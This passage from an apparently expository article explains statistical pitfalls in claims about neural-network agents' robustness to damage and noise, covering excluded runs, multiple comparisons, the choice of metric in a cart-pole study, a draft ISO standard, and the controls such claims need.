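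### Agents that never reached the test

Phua excluded copies that matched the solver on 95% or less of the steps, and doesn't report how many were excluded. The results therefore apply only to agents that learned the task. Excluding the others is reasonable for someone who can check an agent before using it, but someone choosing a training method also needs to know how often training fails. If a researcher trained 30 copies, excluded 10 and found that the other 20 all survived damage, only two-thirds of the trained copies would be both competent and robust.

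Exclusion can also bias a comparison. If 20 of 21 copies of one architecture pass the check but only 20 of 40 copies of another do, the second group contains only the better half of that architecture's agents. Laboratories sometimes exclude rats that perform poorly, partly because biologists have identified genes that impair performance on particular tasks. Patterson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify dropping bad runs.

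The interquartile mean, a popular summary, excludes agents less visibly, by leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With sixteen copies at 100% and four at 14%, the ordinary mean is 83%, but the interquartile mean is 100%. This makes it a poor choice for checking whether some agents break.

### Analyses chosen after seeing the data

A robustness study can produce false positives because it makes many comparisons. For example, four perturbations at six doses, each measured in three ways, give 72 comparisons. If no perturbation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would still be 98%. Krishnamachari therefore advises choosing one primary measure before running the experiment and reporting the secondary measures whether or not the results are favorable.

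When many tests are unavoidable, researchers can make each one stricter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models with random rewards and applied Holm's correction within each of seven groups of tests, 290 tests in all. Holm's method sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In a group of 15 tests, the smallest p-value must be no larger than about 0.003 for any result to count as significant.

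Another safeguard is to develop hypotheses on some agents and test them on new ones. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) studied networks that damage their own parts and learn to predict the effects of damage they have not yet tried. Tomaszewski registered hypotheses in advance and tested them on 30 new seeds. As the number of paired lesions available for learning rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and 28 of the 30 seeds showed the expected trend. Another hypothesis, that the networks could identify parts that work only in combination, failed. Because Tomaszewski had registered it in advance, its failure counts as a result to report.

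Phua did no power analysis beforehand and treats the effect sizes and thresholds as exploratory. That description is fair, and anyone who quotes the L75 values should include it.

### The same damage, two verdicts

Even with enough data, the choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Towards Self-Organized Control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) trained a grid of 32 × 32 cells to balance a pole on a cart. Each cell repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states, using a small network that all the cells share. Some cells receive the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and two others provide the scores for pushing left or right.

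Variengien and colleagues ran one trained controller with and without random noise in its updates. They also damaged it by replacing the contents of a circular patch of cells with random values, on average once every two actions. They did 100 runs for each condition. The first two rows of the table give the average number of steps before failure, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the other rows are calculated from these averages.

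| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, undamaged | 13,273 (11,905) | 1,296 (899) |
| Steps, damaged | 2,598 (2,241) | 740 (473) |
| Steps lost | About 10,700 | About 560 |
| Share of steps kept | 20% | 57% |
| Extra failures per 10,000 steps | 3.1 | 5.8 |

Under damage, the controller without noise still balances the pole 3.5 times as long as the one with noise, but the one with noise keeps a much larger share of its original performance. The last row compares the risk of failure per step, which is 1/T for an average run of T steps if the risk is the same at every step. By this measure, damage adds less risk to the controller without noise, although it multiplies that controller's small initial risk by five.

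The spreads are very wide, but with 100 runs per condition the standard errors are less than a tenth of the averages, so chance does not explain the reversal. Individual runs are much less predictable. Under the constant-risk assumption, which fits the runs with noise less well, the damaged controller would last longer with noise than without it in about one pair of runs in five. All these runs come from a single trained controller. Variengien and colleagues state that their main conclusions hold for other trained copies, but these figures don't measure how much the copies differ.

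Someone who can reset the cart every 1,000 steps needs to know how well a controller performs after damage. The share of normal performance it keeps is more informative about its relative sensitivity to damage. Reporting performance before and after damage lets readers work out either measure.

### What a draft standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. ISO (2021) gives an overview of existing methods, ISO (2023) is a standard on mathematical methods for proving robustness, and ISO (2025) covers statistical methods. In June 2026, ISO still listed this third part as a draft, at the close of voting.

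The draft requires developers to describe the system's intended conditions of use, list the perturbations it should withstand, and set and justify a threshold before the assessment. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Under one of the draft's methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold.

Setting the threshold in advance prevents developers from adjusting it to fit the results, but the measured drop alone can mislead. If the maximum allowed drop were 1,000 steps, the cart-pole controller with noise would pass and the one without noise would fail, even though the one without noise balances the pole far longer under the same damage. Requiring a minimum level of performance would prevent this. A measured drop could also fall just below the threshold by chance, so it would be safer to compare the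 drop's upper confidence limit with the threshold. The draft mainly covers changes to a network's inputs. Its approach would also suit lesions and latent noise, but developers would have to specify those perturbations themselves.

### Which controls does the claim need?

A claim about why an agent survives a fault needs controls that rule out other explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
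|---|---|
| Equal performance before damage | One agent had less to lose |
| Equal numbers of parameters | A larger network is more robust whatever its design |
| The same training signals | Extra training made the difference |
| Random lesions of equal size | Any lesion that large does as much harm |
| Noise scaled to the normal variation of the activations | One agent merely stores larger numbers |
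| Several replacement values | The inserted value did the harm |
| A retrained readout | The information survived, but the old readout could not use it |

Phua's comparison of B2 with B1 lacked equal parameters and equal training signals, so it cannot show that the self-model made B2 robust.

Some controls conflict. If one architecture learns more slowly than another, giving both the same training leaves them with different starting scores, but training the slower one for longer gives it more experience. Reporting both comparisons is better than choosing one.

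Shuffling is another useful control when a result depends on matching causes to effects. Tomaszewski gave two predictors the same lesions and measured effects, but for one of them shuffled which effect belonged to which lesion. The predictor with shuffled pairs had an average error of 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the one with the correct pairs. The better predictor must have learned something about particular lesions, beyond how harmful lesions usually are.

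### A template, filled in

The table gives each part of a robustness claim about B2's tolerance of latent noise, as well as the sample, the known exceptions and the untested explanations.

| Blank | Entry for Phua's B2 |
|---|---|
| Agents | One B2 design, trained for 8,000 episodes to copy a solver, with an extra signal for rating confidence |
| Sample | 20 copies that learned the task, with 50 episodes per noise level; number of excluded copies unknown |
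| Perturbation | Independent Gaussian noise in every workspace number, added between writing and reading |
| Doses | σ up to 0.50, where the stored numbers normally have a standard deviation of 1 |
| Task | Reporting two cues in an empty room, in episodes of at most 32 steps |
| Result | Average report accuracy above 80% at the highest dose; B1 falls to 75% at about 0.04 |
| Known exceptions | Two of five pilot copies fell to 75% at about 0.167 |
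| Untested explanations | The extra training signal and the larger number of parameters |

The claim would be: "B2 agents that have learned this two-cue task report the cues with an average accuracy above 80% under independent workspace noise of up to half the normal variation. Some copies may fail at a third of that noise level, and we do not know why B2 outperforms B1."
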